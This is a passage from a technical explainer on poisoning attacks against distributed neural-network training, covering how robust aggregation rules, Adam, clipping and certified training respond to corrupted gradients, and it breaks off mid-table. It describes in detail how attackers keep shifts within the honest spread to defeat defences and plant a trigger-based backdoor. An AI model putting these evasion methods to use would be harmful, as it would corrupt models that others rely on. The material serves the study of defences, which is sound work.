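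The server can also clip each worker's gradient before combining them. If it then averages the gradients, f attackers among n workers can push a component by roughly fc/n when honest values are small, where c is the clipping limit. With 9 attackers among 39 workers, that is 0.23c. Replacing the average with a robust rule does not always lower this limit. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that when every gradient has a norm of at most C, replacing one honest worker's gradient can move Krum's output by 2C, the largest distance possible. The coordinate-wise median can move by at least as much, but it can only move that far in one component if the other workers are already split between the two extremes.

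A related method, centred clipping, limits each gradient's distance from a reference point and then averages. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* gives an example in which clipping fails to remove an error in one component. All the honest gradients equal the reference point, and the attackers' gradients differ from it in one component by half the clipping radius. Every gradient is within the radius, so the server clips nothing. With 9 attackers among 39 workers, the average is off by 12% of the radius, whereas a median would have no error.

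Clipping is most useful when the aggregation rule fails. If the server uses only some of the workers in each round, Byzantine workers may occasionally be in the majority, and no rule can then recover the honest gradient. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tested this situation with 15 honest and 5 Byzantine workers. In rounds where they had a majority, the Byzantine workers tried to send the model back to its starting point, and none of the robust rules withstood this attack without clipping.

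### Votes on the sign

In signSGD with majority vote, each worker reports only the sign of each gradient component, and the server moves each weight by η in the direction chosen by the majority. An attacker who reverses the vote causes an error of 2η, regardless of the size of the false gradient, because the weight goes down by η when it should have gone up by η.

Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, proved that training still converges against attackers who see everything and cooperate, as long as their share of the workers is below:

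```
1 − 1/(2p)
```

Here p is the probability that an honest worker reports the correct sign. If p is 0.9, the vote tolerates attackers making up 44% of the workers. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) reports an earlier test in which a large image classifier kept learning when three of seven machines sent reversed signs.

Attackers can control the vote on a single weight much more easily when its gradient component is small compared with the noise, because honest workers are then almost guessing the sign. If the true component is one-tenth of the noise, Mengoli and colleagues' bound guarantees only that p, the probability that an honest worker gets the sign right, is at least 0.525, and the tolerated share of attackers falls to about 5%. A few attackers could then decide the vote on that weight in most rounds while losing the votes on weights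 with clearer gradients.

The vote is even less reliable when workers have different data. In *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020), Jin, Huang and colleagues let each worker choose its reported sign at random, with probabilities that depend on the size of the component. This allows a proof of convergence with differing data, but the number of attackers the method can tolerate in a component is at most the sum of the honest values divided by a bound on the largest of them. If 31 honest values average one-tenth of that bound, the limit is three attackers. A newer sign-based method, in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (2026), updates the model as each report arrives. It learned MNIST with 24% of its workers Byzantine, but its convergence proof assumes that all workers have the same objective.

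### How far Adam moves a weight after one spike

Adam, a widely used optimiser that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), divides a running average of each gradient component by a measure of the component's recent size. With the default settings, and leaving out small corrections that matter mainly early in training, the update for one weight is:

```
m = 0.9 × previous m + 0.1 × gradient component
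v = 0.999 × previous v + 0.001 × (gradient component)²
change in weight = −η × m / √v
```

If an attacker sends a gradient with one component of very large size M, then m becomes about 0.1M and √v about 0.032M. The update divides m by √v, so M cancels and the weight moves by about 3.2η, however large M is.

The weight keeps moving in the same direction after that first step, because the spike remains in m and shrinks by 10% per update, while √v hardly changes. The next steps are 2.8η, 2.6η and so on, and all the steps, including the first, add up to about 32η. With Kingma and Ba's default learning rate of 0.001, the weight ends up off by about 0.03.

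The spike also suppresses honest updates to the same weight, because it stays in v for much longer than in m. After a spike 1,000 times the usual gradient, honest gradients at first move the weight by only about 3% of their normal amount, and recovery to 70% takes about 6,900 updates. Spikes of this size also occur without an attacker, so a server cannot treat every spike as evidence of poisoning. *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found gradient components up to 1,000 times their typical size in language-model training.

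Their remedy is to shrink any gradient component that is far above its recent level and to reset m and v at regular intervals. This clipping protects later updates more than it limits the first one. If the threshold is 50 times the recent level, clipping reduces the first step only from 3.2η to about 2.7η, but later honest updates to that weight shrink by about half instead of 97%.

A series of false gradients can produce a larger step than one spike. Kingma and Ba give an upper limit of 3.2η, for a component that has been zero in every earlier update. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (Patitucci and Mokhtari, 2026) gives a higher limit, which works out at 7.3η for the default settings. An attacker can approach this limit by making each false gradient about 11% larger than the one before, so that m builds up faster than √v.

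These limits assume decay rates of 0.9 for m and 0.999 for v. If v's rate is 0.95 instead, a single spike moves the weight by only 0.45η at first and about 6η in total, and honest updates recover after about 200 steps. If v's rate is below 0.81 (the square of 0.9), the spike can fade from v before it fades from m, and Patitucci and Mokhtari proved that the step can then grow with the size of the spike.

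They recommend dividing the gradient by its recent size before taking the running average, as their own optimiser and an earlier one called LaProp do. This keeps the response to a spike bounded whatever the decay rates, but it does not limit a deliberate attacker more tightly than Adam does. With the default rates, a series of rapidly growing spikes can bring LaProp's steps close to 32η each, more than four times Adam's limit.

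With Adam, a defence that allows a large push does not limit the error much more than one that allows an unlimited push. In the example with 9 attackers, Krum lets through a push of about 380 times the noise, which moves the weight by almost the full 3.2η. The coordinate-wise median reduces the push to 0.4 times the noise in one worker's gradient. Adam then moves the weight by only about 0.2η immediately and less than 2η in total, if the honest component averages zero.

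## What happens to that error during the rest of training?

A poisoned update can leave an error in just one weight, but the next honest update spreads it to other weights, as happened in the small network.

Six of that network's eight weights influence score A, and each of their gradient components is proportional to the gap between score A and its target of 3. The wrong value of w changes that gap, so all six components are wrong at the next step.

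| Weight | Error before the next honest step | Error after it |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ to h₁ (w) | −0.5 | −0.24 |
| x₁ to h₁ | 0 | 0.13 |
| x₁ to h₂ | 0 | 0.12 |
| x₂ to h₂ | 0 | 0.24 |
| h₁ to A | 0 | 0.15 |
| h₂ to A | 0 | 0.12 |

The absolute errors now add up to 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the sensitivity factor for w no longer limits the change in score A. The factor is 2.16 in the honest network, so an error of 0.24 in w alone could change score A by at most 0.51. The poisoned network's score is 0.63 higher than the honest one (3.40 against 2.77), because the errors in the other weights raise the score by more than the low value of w reduces it.

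The second derivatives of the loss determine how the error spreads. Each entry of the Hessian, the matrix of these derivatives, measures how fast one weight's gradient component changes as that weight or another changes. The entry for w with itself is 5.29, so with η = 0.1 an honest step multiplies the error in w by 1 − 0.529, or 0.47. The entry for w and the weight from x₂ to h₂ is 4.83, so the error of −0.5 in w causes an error of 0.1 × 4.83 × 0.5 = 0.24 in the other weight.

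### How fast the total error can grow

To bound the error over many steps, we can compare two copies of a network that start with the same weights and see the same examples in the same order. One trains normally, while an attacker changes the other's combined gradient at every step by a vector of length at most a. If the attacker corrupts a single component, a is the largest change that can get through the aggregation rule.

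Suppose the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant B, so that moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most B times that distance. Each step of gradient descent then increases the ℓ2 distance between the two copies by at most ηB times the current distance, plus ηa for the new push:

```
new distance ≤ (1 + ηB) × old distance + ηa
```

The distance starts at zero. Applying the inequality T times gives a geometric series:

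```
distance after T steps ≤ ηa × (1 + (1 + ηB) + … + (1 + ηB)^(T−1))
                       = (a/B) × ((1 + ηB)^T − 1)
```

The limit is much lower if the loss is convex and η is at most 2/B. An honest step then cannot move the two copies further apart, so the distance grows only through the pushes and is at most Tηa. If the loss is also μ-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, an honest step with η at most 1/B multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ημ. The effect of each push therefore shrinks with every later step, and the distance never exceeds a/μ.

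With η = 0.01, B = 10 and a = 0.01, the limits are:

| Type of loss | Limit | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss with constant B | (a/B)((1 + ηB)^T − 1) | 13.8 | 2.5 × 10³⁸ |
| Convex | Tηa | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Strongly convex, μ = 1 | a/μ | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The exponential limit also applies when the attacker acts only once. An error of 0.0001 introduced at the first step could grow to 1.25 over the next 99 honest steps. On a convex loss, it would stay at or below 0.0001.

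Neural-network losses are not convex, so only the exponential limit is valid for them, and it requires a finite constant B. ReLU networks have no such constant, because some gradient components jump when a unit switches on or off. With smooth activation functions, B is finite only while the weights stay within a bounded region. The error can grow exponentially where the loss curves downwards at rate B, as on a ridge, where two nearby starting points move down opposite sides. But a loss that cannot fall below zero cannot keep curving downwards at that rate, so the limit is far too high for a long training run.

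Multiplying any of these distances by L_θ, the Lipschitz constant for changes to all the weights, gives a limit on the change in the output. We need the constant for all the weights because the error may have spread to any of them. Adam's running averages m and v also carry errors from step to step, so the recursion would have to include them if training uses Adam.

### Damage that honest training leaves in place

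In the 2018 experiments on handwritten digits, 950 honest updates did not undo the damage from 50 poisoned ones. On a strongly convex loss with ημ = 0.01, that many honest steps would shrink the distance between the two copies to less than a ten-thousandth of its value. On a non-convex loss, honest training reduces the loss starting from wherever the attacker left the weights, which may lead to a much worse solution.

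Damage can last if a ReLU unit gets stuck at zero. If the attacker had shifted the gradient component for w by more than 10 instead of 5, w would have fallen below −0.3 and the sum inside h₁ would have been negative. The unit would then output zero, and the gradient components for its incoming and outgoing weights would also be zero, so honest training on this example would never change those weights. The network could still reach its target through h₂, but it would have lost half its hidden layer. In a larger network, training on other examples may switch such a unit back on, unless its sum is negative for all of them. We can't tell from the accuracies published in 2018 whether units stuck at zero caused the lasting damage.

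### Enclosing every possible outcome

A program can follow one training run and calculate how far an attack could have moved each weight, instead of relying on a constant B. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called Abstract Gradient Training. The method keeps an interval for each weight and widens it during training so that it always contains every value an attack could have produced.

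All the intervals start with zero width, because the attacker does not control the initial weights. For each batch of examples, the program runs the network forwards using intervals in place of numbers, which gives a range for every activation and score. It then runs backwards to get a range for each gradient component of each example. It widens the range of the average gradient to allow for the worst changes to any n examples in the batch, and updates the intervals:

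```
new lower end = old lower end − η × largest possible gradient component
new upper end = old upper end − η × smallest possible gradient component
```

The final intervals form a box that contains the whole reachable set. To certify a prediction, the program passes a test input through the network with these intervals as weights and checks that the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class. The certified accuracy is a lower limit on the network's accuracy under any permitted attack. The method works for ReLU networks, but its guarantees hold only for a fixed starting point, order of examples and training settings.

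Under this update rule, intervals can never shrink, even when honest training would pull the weights back together, because each step widens an interval by η times the width of the gradient's range. Suppose the attacker in the small network can push the gradient component for w by anything from 0 to 5, once. After that step, w lies between 0.2 and 0.7, and its next gradient component lies between −1.84 and 0.81. The interval update then gives a range of 0.12 to 0.88 for w, but the true range is only 0.38 to 0.62. The computed range is too wide because the update combines w = 0.2 with the gradient for w = 0.7, and the reverse. On a loss with constant upward curvature B, the same mistake multiplies an interval's width by 1 + ηB at every step, although the true error shrinks.

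### Exact limits for a tiny model

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the width is unnecessary in *Abstract Gradient Training*. They wrote an entire training run as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables represent which examples the attacker changed and which parts of the model were active. A solver then finds the smallest and largest final value of each weight.

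The test model had 10 parameters and learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. It trained on 128 points for 14 updates, and the attacker could flip one label.

| Method | Total width of the intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Exact program, one update at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
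| Exact program, five updates at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact program, whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Sosnin and colleagues also retrained the model with every possible label flip. For each weight, the lowest and highest values they got matched the ends of the interval from the exact whole-run program, so that interval could not be any narrower. The intervals from interval arithmetic were 22 times as wide in total.

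Most of this excess comes from turning the result back into a box after every update, which gives a width of 198.5 even when each update is solved exactly. A box records the range of each weight but not which values occur together, so later updates allow for combinations that no attack could produce. Even the exact final intervals have this problem when the program uses them to certify predictions, although in this test it left only a small gap between the certified regions and the points where a label flip could change the answer.

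Mixed-integer programming is too slow for larger models, so the other poisoning experiments used intervals.

| Task | Part of the model in training | Passes through the data | Largest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | Usually one hidden layer of 50 units | 1 | 10,000 |
| Recognising digits from 32 features | A linear classifier | 3 | 60,000 |
| Detecting abnormal retinal scans | The dense layer of a small pre-trained network | 2 | 6,000 |
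| Predicting steering angles | The dense layers of a pre-trained network | 2 | 10,000 |

For electricity use, the limits on the prediction error remained informative even when the attacker could make small changes to all 10,000 examples in a batch. For retinal scans, the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before this round of training when about 600 of the 6,000 labels in a batch were wrong. When the attacker could alter the images instead, changes of 0.02 per pixel to about 500 scans had the same effect.

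The digit classifier's batch contained all the training data, so its three passes were only three updates. Sosnin and colleagues compared their results with Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that trains thousands of models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote. That defence always gave stronger guarantees against false labels, but they estimate that it took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for theirs.

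According to both papers, useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The intervals also widen with the learning rate and the size of the network. These experiments show that certificates are possible for small models and short periods of further training, but those conditions are far from the long runs that produce modern networks.

### One corrupted gradient component

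The attackers in both papers alter, remove or replace training examples, so none of the threat models directly describes a corrupted gradient component. The threat model for replaced examples still covers this case if the training program clips every component of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. To allow for n replaced examples, Sosnin and colleagues let every component of n gradients take any value in that range, even if no real example could produce those gradients. An attacker who falsifies one component of those n gradients stays within the same limits.

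The resulting certificate would be valid but weaker than necessary, because the intervals of all d weights widen at every step to allow for corruption that affects only one. A version for the 2018 attack could widen the range of a single gradient component by the amount the attacker can change it, then update all the intervals as before. The other weights' intervals would widen only as the error spread to them. If the attacker could choose any component but had to attack the same one at every step, the program would need a separate run for each weight, or 80,000 runs for the 2018 digit classifier. None of the published experiments tests this version.

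### Estimates without a guarantee

If a guarantee is unnecessary, calculus gives much cheaper answers. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and an attacker then adds the same small vector p to every gradient. Training settles at a new point where the honest gradient cancels p. The weights move by approximately:

```
change in the weights ≈ −(inverse of the Hessian) × p
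```

Along a direction where the loss has curvature c, the shift is the size of the push divided by c. A push of 0.01 causes a shift of 0.001 if the curvature is 10, but 0.1 if the curvature is 0.1. On a strongly convex loss, no curvature is smaller than μ, so the shift cannot exceed the earlier limit of a/μ.

Influence functions use the same calculation to estimate how a trained model would change without a particular training example. Sosnin and colleagues note that these estimates can be inaccurate for non-convex models. The formula describes a single minimum, and it is unreliable if the loss is almost flat in some direction or if the attack moves training towards a different solution.

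Another option is to differentiate through the whole training run. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, use the term metagradient for the rate at which a final result, such as the test loss, changes with some feature of the training setup. The calculation starts from the finished model and works backwards. Let A_t be the list of rates at which the final result changes with each weight before step t. For gradient descent:

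```
A_t = A_(t+1) × (identity matrix − η × Hessian at step t)
```

These lists let us estimate the effect of one poisoned gradient component. A push of P at step t changes the weight by −ηP, so the final result changes by about −ηP times that weight's entry in A_(t+1). A single backward pass gives this estimate for every weight at every step, and the estimate accounts for how the error spreads. In the small network, suppose the final result is score A after one more honest step. The entry for w after the poisoned step is then −1.64, so a push of 5 should raise the score by 0.82. The true change is 0.63. The estimate has the right direction but is about 30% too large because a push of 5 is not small.

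The backward pass needs the weights from every step, and storing them all takes too much memory. Engstrom and colleagues save only some of them and repeat parts of the training to recover the rest. For a run of 1,000 steps, one version of their method would keep roughly 20 sets of weights at a time and need about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. They report that the method can handle models with billions of parameters.

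However, Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients for standard training runs are often infinite and generally unhelpful for improving the setup. They attribute this to abrupt changes in the result of training as the setup varies. Such values could also arise from the formula, because multiplying by a thousand matrices that each slightly enlarge some direction can produce an enormous number. They therefore changed the training procedure so that its result varies more smoothly with the setup.

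With that change, Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to design poisoned data that reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. Such an attack gives a lower bound on the worst damage poisoning can do, and Abstract Gradient Training gives an upper bound, but for realistic networks the two bounds are still far apart.

### A single changed weight at the start of training

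In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how much a small error grows. They trained a network to a chosen point, made two copies, changed one slightly and trained both to the end with identical data and random choices. Most of the tests used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

They compared the finished copies by measuring the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A high barrier means the copies have settled in separate valleys of the loss. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to cause a high barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar effect from a change of size 10⁻⁷ early in training.

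The effect faded quickly. The same changes caused much lower barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, caused any barrier. The distance between the copies also did not grow exponentially, so the worst-case recursion describes these runs poorly. Kwok and colleagues found that wide, shallow networks and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made training more stable, while Adam made it less stable.

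Pre-trained networks were usually much more stable than new ones. But for some language tasks, the BERT model with the most pre-training was the least stable during further training, so we can't assume that long pre-training always protects a model from small errors.

If changing one weight at the start can send training into another valley, the true reachable set must be large, and even a perfect certification method would have to enclose widely separated networks. Abstract Gradient Training has a better chance of producing useful certificates when training starts from a stable pre-trained network, as in its experiments on retinal scans and steering.

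Two networks can be far apart without either being worse. Kwok and colleagues trained their networks long enough to reach similar accuracy, and averaging the outputs of two diverging copies often worked better when the copies differed more. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy therefore gains nothing by steering training towards a different but equally accurate network. But two equally accurate networks can still disagree about individual photographs, which may be enough for an attacker with one particular target.

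### When hardware corrupts the gradient

Faulty chips sometimes return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. During training, this can corrupt gradients much as an attacker would, except that nobody chooses which values change. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google estimated this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, and that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to it.

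Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had removed from service. They paired each with a healthy machine running identical training. To measure the error from a single step, they reset the faulty machine's weights to the correct values after every update. The gradient error was at most 5.1% of the length of the true gradient, and on 12 of the machines it stayed below 2%.

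When Ma and colleagues stopped correcting the weights, the two copies drifted steadily apart during pre-training, although their training losses stayed nearly identical. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, but then its weights also began to drift quickly. Most machines drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues concluded that once an error has started the drift, the shape of the loss drives it. In the recursion, this means that the growth of the existing distance matters more than the new pushes.

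They also trained Mistral-7B further on six question-answering tasks. On most machines, accuracy was close to normal, and the answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would if the training data had been reordered. On one machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on the CosmosQA questions, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 91% for the healthy one. The loss jumped similarly on two other machines in the middle of training, but those models recovered. An error near the end can therefore be especially harmful because little training remains to correct it.

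In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped bits in the numbers that enter matrix multiplications while training small language models, so that they could control where the errors occurred. Faults in the forward pass, which computes the output, rarely had a lasting effect on the loss. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, were much more dangerous. They raised the gradient's norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and in a few runs to infinity. The training program clipped the norm to 1, but clipping can leave an update that consists almost entirely of the corrupted values, as in the single-component examples of the previous section.

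When Altenbernd and colleagues tested individual bits and operations, every run with faults ended with different weights from the fault-free run, but a larger difference in the weights did not always mean a larger loss. They assume that the outcome depends strongly on which weights change. That would fit the large differences in sensitivity between weights, although they did not test individual weights.

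An error's immediate effect can also be a poor guide to its lasting effect. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into different parts of two small language models and recorded both the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end. Faults in the feed-forward layers caused large jumps that mostly faded, while faults in the queries and keys of self-attention barely changed the loss at first but left some of the largest increases at the end. A sensitivity factor measures only an error's immediate effect on the output, so it could rank these two kinds of fault in the wrong order.

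In another test, Xia and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters and injected errors 813 times, corrupting ten values each time. Its final weights differed from those of the fault-free model by only 0.69% of their overall size, and its training loss was 0.017 higher. Even so, the two models disagreed about the most likely next token at about 6% of positions. Corrupting 100,000 values each time instead made training break down completely.

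## Is it enough to limit the error in each weight separately?

The coordinate-wise median and similar rules keep the error in any one weight small, but they allow an error of that size in every weight at once. In the small network, the smallest change to a single weight that makes the two classes tie is 0.333. A limit of 0.1 per weight would therefore stop every attack on a single weight, but not an attack on all eight, because the classes tie if each weight moves by 0.071 in whichever direction favours class B.

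Small errors add up because, to first order, the change in the output is the sum of the changes that each error would cause alone:

```
change in output ≈ sum over weights of (slope for that weight × its error)

largest change if no error exceeds ε = ε × sum of the absolute slopes
```

For the margin of the small network, the absolute slopes add up to 7, and 7 × 0.071 is the whole margin of 0.5.

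The total effect of the errors depends heavily on their signs. Suppose 80,000 weights have slopes of equal size and each weight is off by ε. If every error has the sign that does the most harm, the output changes 80,000 times as much as it would with one faulty weight. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 283 (the square root of 80,000) times the effect of one.

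The length of the false gradient also grows with √d, since a shift of ε in each of d components has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. The table applies this to the earlier estimates for the MNIST network with 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers, where s is the noise in one component of an honest gradient. It also includes norm bounding, which clips each worker's gradient before averaging and which *FedGraM* (2025) describes as widely used in practice. The clipping limit is the typical length of the noise in an honest gradient, √d × s.

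| Rule | Largest shift in one component | Largest total shift (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 380 s | 380 s |
| Bulyan with Krum | 1.1 s | 310 s |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5 s | 140 s |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.4 s | 110 s |
| Norm bounding | 65 s | 65 s |

Bulyan cuts the shift in one weight by a factor of about 350, but it cuts the total shift across all weights by less than a fifth. Norm bounding allows the smallest total shift, but an attacker can still put all of it into one weight.

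The noise in honest gradients also has a large total length, but it changes direction at every update and largely averages out, whereas a repeated shift accumulates. With plain gradient descent, a shift of 0.4 s per update moves a weight by 40ηs after 100 updates, if nothing pulls it back. The noise in the average of 30 honest gradients moves it by about 1.8ηs over the same period.

### Shifts within the honest spread

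*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small shifts can defeat rules designed to stop large errors. The attackers shifted every value they sent away from the honest participants' average by a small, fixed number of standard deviations. They estimated the average and standard deviation from their own data.

The tests used the same network designs as the 2018 experiments, with 51 workers. (The workers sent updated weights instead of gradients, but the arithmetic is the same.) To find out how much harm a given shift does, Baruch and colleagues first applied it to all the workers, with no defence:

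| Shift in every weight | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 standard deviation | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 77.8% | 17.5% |

They then gave the attacker control of about a fifth of the workers on CIFAR-10 and used a shift of one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. These falls must be relative to the original accuracy of 59.6%, so the resulting accuracies would be roughly 20%, 29%, 33% and 43%.

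Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift to a fifth of its size, but it is still a poor defence because a single worker can move an average anywhere. Krum, which selects the gradient closest to its neighbours, did worst because the false gradients were closer to the others than the honest ones were. A false gradient that is z standard deviations from the honest average in every component has a squared distance of about (1 + z²) × ds² from each honest gradient, while two honest gradients have a squared distance of about 2ds² from each other. For any z below 1, the false gradient is closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other. It is also usually shorter than they are, because it lacks their individual noise, so a limit on length would not catch it either.

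Much smaller shifts were enough to plant a backdoor. The attackers, who controlled 12 of the 51 workers, trained their own copy of the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image had a bright square in one corner, while keeping each weight within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest workers' average. Under Bulyan, the MNIST model gave that answer for 99.9% of images with the square, and its accuracy on normal images was 95.3%, less than one point lower than without the attack. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 84% of images with the square under Bulyan, and accuracy on normal images fell by 8 points. Under a trimmed mean, it worked on 81%, and accuracy fell by 4 points.

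The backdoor probably worked with such small shifts because training chose the direction of each one. The attack on overall accuracy moved every weight the same way, regardless of whether that raised or lowered the loss, so many of the shifts' effects must have cancelled out.

### Using the history of each worker

A shift that looks like noise in one round is easier to recognise over many rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a rule has to make use of this. Their theorem covers every rule that ignores which worker sent which gradient in earlier rounds, including Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean. For any such rule, and with enough workers, there is a strongly convex problem on which the loss stays above its minimum by an amount of the order of:

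```
(f/n) × σ² / μ
```

Here f/n is the Byzantine share of the workers, σ² is the variance of an honest gradient and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. More rounds of training do not remove this error. A rule with a memory can avoid it, but only if the same workers are Byzantine throughout. If different workers could turn Byzantine in each round, the theorem would apply to every rule.

One remedy is worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its own gradients, like the one Adam keeps as m. With the same decay rate of 0.9 and independent noise, the spread among honest workers falls to about 23% of its former size. Averaging does not shrink a shift that is the same in every round, so the attacker must make its shift less than a quarter as large to stay within the honest spread. Every limit given as a multiple of s in the table of rules above falls in the same proportion.

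In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) trained 440 models to compare momentum applied at the workers with the usual practice of applying it at the server, after aggregation. On MNIST, with 12 Byzantine workers among 51, the attack of Baruch and colleagues lowered the best accuracy by 15% when the server applied momentum, but by 1% with worker momentum and Bulyan. On CIFAR-10, moving momentum to the workers raised accuracy under the median by as much as 50%.

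However, no theorem explains those results. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that in 394 of the 400 runs under attack, the honest gradients were too noisy at every step for Krum's convergence proof to apply. The noise was often ten to a hundred times too large. They also warn that worker momentum can increase the noise relative to the true gradient when training changes direction a lot, as it does near a minimum, because successive gradients then partly cancel.

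Karimireddy and colleagues combined worker momentum with centred clipping, using the previous round's combined update as the reference point. They proved that training then converges. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 5 Byzantine workers among 25, accuracy under Baruch and colleagues' attack was close to accuracy without an attacker. But the guarantee for centred clipping covers Byzantine shares of up to 10%, half the share in those tests, and its error limit contains a factor of 4,000.

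Centred clipping's success against small shifts also depended on their size. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, repeated the attack on centred clipping with worker momentum switched on. Accuracy was 82% with a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, 66% with 0.5 and 50% with 1. Clipping shortened the largest shifts but left them pointing in nearly the same direction from one round to the next, so they kept adding up.

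Their test of the coordinate-wise median shows even more clearly that accuracy can fall sharply when the error in each weight is limited separately. When the false values were at least one standard deviation from the average, the median always selected an honest worker's value, yet accuracy fell from about 88% to between 47% and 50%. With 20 honest values and 5 false ones all on one side, the median is about 0.3 standard deviations from the centre of the honest values, and this shift occurs in every weight.

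### Adding larger shifts in sensitive weights

Özfatura and colleagues then designed a hybrid attack that shifts sensitive weights more than the rest. Most weights get a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations in their main tests, while the sensitive ones, around 0.5% of the total, get 1.5. If the noise is equal across weights, these larger shifts increase the false gradient's distance from the honest average by only about 8%, so they have little effect on rules that measure distance. In practice, the chosen weights often had unusually noisy gradients, which makes the increase larger.

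The attackers choose the sensitive weights with a pruning method that scores each weight by the size of weight × gradient component, the same product that Datta and colleagues used to find important weights in language models. The method removes low-scoring weights in stages and recalculates the scores after each stage. The attackers also include biases and the parameters of batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of a layer, because pruning researchers usually regard these as too sensitive to remove.

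In the main tests, 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and all honest workers used momentum. The figures below are averages of three runs, using a version of the attack that limits how many of the chosen weights are in the final layer. GAS is a defence that cuts each gradient into pieces, here 1,000, and looks for outliers in each piece.

| Rule | No attack | Small shifts only | Hybrid attack | Hybrid attack, differing data |
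|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulyan | 87.6% | 47.1% | 31.3% | 9.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 87.8% | 72.8% | 39.5% | 10.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88.0% | 45.1% | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 89.2% | 55.8% | 16.3% | 9.8% |
| Geometric median | 88.2% | 48.7% | 42.7% | 10.0% |
| Centred clipping | 87.4% | 80.7% | 33.9% | 17.6% |
| GAS with Krum | 87.7% | 81.0% | 59.5% | 10.0% |
| GAS with Bulyan | 87.6% | 81.1% | 52.5% | 9.2% |

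In the last column, the workers' data contained different mixtures of the ten classes. Accuracy was still between 80% and 88% without an attack, but under attack most of the models did no better than guessing. The honest workers' gradients vary more when their data differ, so a rule that accepts this variation must also accept larger shifts from an attacker.

Some of these numbers are inconsistent within the paper. For what appears to be the same attack on the trimmed mean, another table gives 63.4% instead of 39.5%. For Multi-Krum, in the version without the limit on the final layer, the paper gives both 15.5% and 72.4%. The hybrid attack clearly does more harm than small shifts alone against most of the rules, but how much more is uncertain for the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum.

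Limiting both the individual components and the whole gradient helped in some cases. Özfatura and colleagues tried a rule that first pulls extreme values in each component towards the others, then applies Multi-Krum. When the data were similar, it reached 80% against small shifts and 54% against the hybrid attack, much better than Bulyan. When the data differed, it reached 65% against the hybrid attack but 30% against small shifts, slightly worse than Bulyan's 35%.

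They also tested eight other defences, some as recent as 2025, against the hybrid attack. With similar data, three kept accuracy above 83%. With differing data, accuracy fell below 17% under seven of the defences, but LASA, a 2025 defence, kept it at 70%. LASA sets small components to zero and compares the length and signs of each layer's update. When Özfatura and colleagues adapted their attack to these checks, accuracy under LASA fell to 11%.

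### Does it matter which weights get the larger shifts?

If sensitivity explains the damage, larger shifts in sensitive weights should do more harm than equally large shifts in random ones. Özfatura and colleagues compared the two. The table gives the average accuracy over all eight rules, first with similar data and then with differing data. Lower accuracy means a more harmful attack.

| Share of weights with larger shifts | Random | Random, plus biases and normalisation | Pruning score, plus biases and normalisation |
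|---|---|---|---|
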